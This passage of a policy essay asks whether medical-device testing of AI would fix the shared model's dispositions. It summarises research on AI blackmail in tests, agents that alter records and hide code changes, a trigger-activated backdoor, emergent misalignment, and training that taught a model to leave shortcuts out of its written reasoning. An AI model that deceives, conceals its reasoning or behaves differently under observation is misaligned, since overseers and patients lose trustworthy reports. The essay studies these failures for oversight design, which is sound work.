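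The researchers first trained the model on situations like those in the tests. Claude generated thousands of similar dilemmas, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. In a second version, the assistant also tended to discuss its values. They then tried training on conversations less like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

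| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with the assistant's reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind, with reasons and more data | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without a final rewriting step | Similar | 19% |

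Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, most of the gain disappeared, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than their number.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered its misbehaviour score on the tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Anthropic had used such dilemmas in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

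Training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well also reduced blackmail, even though none of this material resembled the tests. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A developer trying to pass a medical test at the lowest cost would probably start by training the model on sample conversations like those in the test. The experiments suggest that this would improve the score but might not change the model's underlying disposition. The test would also no longer be useful as a warning, and a regulator that saw only the score would not notice. Medical training data in which the model explains why it admits uncertainty might carry over further, but a regulator that grades only the device's answers gives the developer no particular reason to produce such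 data.

However, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve several safety benchmarks without making the model less capable. The best methods also reduced the failure on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in audits with longer conversations, and in models more than four times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

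So training against tests can work. Chen and colleagues targeted a named failure, such as deception, and measured it in several ways, while Kutasov and colleagues' weaker datasets imitated one kind of scenario. A regulator that wanted to improve the shared model would do better to test one disposition across many unrelated tasks than to test many medical skills. The FDA's scheme leans towards testing medical skills, as a medical regulator's scheme probably must.

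The result may also depend on the developer. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Models given different documents could end up with different values even when the alignment training was identical. If two developers trained on the same medical conversations, one model might learn to be frank about uncertainty on every subject, while the other might learn only to sound like a cautious doctor.

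Experience with finished models gives more reason for caution. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After making progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic found other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records and hid a change to code. A developer that had trained only for the blackmail tests could have missed the altered records, a failure that would matter a great deal to a hospital.

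### What bad medical advice did to models

Narrow training can also spread harmful behavior to unrelated topics. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on conversations where an assistant gave subtly harmful medical advice. They then asked the models open questions unrelated to medicine, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Models trained on this dataset, or on similar ones about risky investments and dangerous sports, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Some praised domination or suggested crimes. Almost all the answers were still coherent, so the training had not simply broken the models.

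Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* after training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health and other subjects. They also found that further training on just a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour.

In these cases, a medical test would have caught the bad medical advice but not shown that the damage extended further. A maker could pass the test by filtering the medical answers, and the same fine-tuned model could still do harm in the company's customer service or scheduling software.

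A symptom checker that keeps within scope should refuse to discuss non-medical topics, such as ruling the world. The better it does on the scope test, the less testers can learn about the underlying model by adding non-medical questions to the FDA's tests. They would need access to the fine-tuned model without the app's instructions and filters. A maker can arrange that access for a model it has fine-tuned, and the extra test would cost very little.

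A related experiment shows that a fault can stay hidden unless a specific marker is present. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers to about half of their open-ended questions on other subjects when the marker was present, and to fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent. If the marker for such a fault never appeared in medical conversations, testing within medicine would never find it.

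These researchers set out to cause the problem, and a competent device maker would not train on harmful advice. The greater risk is probably a large dataset of old medical conversations that nobody has checked properly. If a device maker trains on it, the effect stays in that company's copy of the model. If the developer adds it to the shared model's training to raise scores on health benchmarks, the effect could reach every customer.

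### The risk in demanding clean explanations

Regulators like AI decisions to come with explanations. Insurance supervisors want reasons for each price, and Japan is concerned that nobody can tell how a driving model reached a decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a regulator might want to inspect that text and rate a device lower if the text contains anything alarming.

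*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, so anyone who read only that reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

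An examiner reading a symptom checker's reasoning might find the sentence "this looks like a test, so I should be thorough", which is valuable evidence that the device may be less thorough with real patients. If the regulator treats the sentence as a failure, the developer has a reason to train the model not to write it, and the model may still be less thorough outside tests. It would be safer to let examiners read the reasoning but base the pass mark on what the device does, and to forbid makers and developers to train on what the examiners find.

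Written reasoning is becoming less informative even without such a penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A rule that relies on written explanations could be outdated before it takes effect.

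### Testing capacity and records

A defender of sector rules could still argue that narrow duties build capacity that alignment work needs, such as people to write tests, keep the questions secret, train markers and store results. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether qualified outsiders could maintain datasets, run parts of the assessment or act as expert markers. WSGR adds that the agency cites two of its existing programmes as possible models, one for accrediting testing laboratories and one for approving tools that many device makers can reuse. Medical customers could fund a laboratory that might not otherwise exist, and if it learned to measure false confidence in medical apps, it could apply the same method to tax advice with new questions.

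The argument is convincing for calibration, resistance to manipulation and conduct at human checkpoints, where medical and general tests differ mainly in content. It is less convincing for hidden aims and behaviour under observation. Researchers who study these want access to a model's internal activity, which a laboratory doesn't have when it tests an app built on a model run by another company. An app maker that uses an open model could provide that access, so laboratories might learn to run such tests on open models first. They would still need a customer willing to pay for a test that no regulator requires.

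Records could be useful sooner. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, which often means finding what in the context led a model to act as it did. A device maker that stored each conversation and the exact model version used would have much of the data needed. If the developer still offered that version, investigators could replay a harmful conversation, changing one detail at a time to see which changes affected the model's answer.

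But device makers would keep these records separately and have little reason to share them, since they would rather not publicize their products' failures. Patient privacy law also limits what they can share. The FDA is better placed to see a pattern, because it could receive reports on many devices that use the same model. If five symptom checkers all lost track of chest pain in long conversations, the shared model would be the likely cause. The agency could spot this only if makers had to name the model and version in their failure reports, which would take almost no effort. It could then raise the fault with the developer, perhaps through a device master file if one existed. Otherwise, the five makers might each build their own workaround, and the developer might never hear about the problem.
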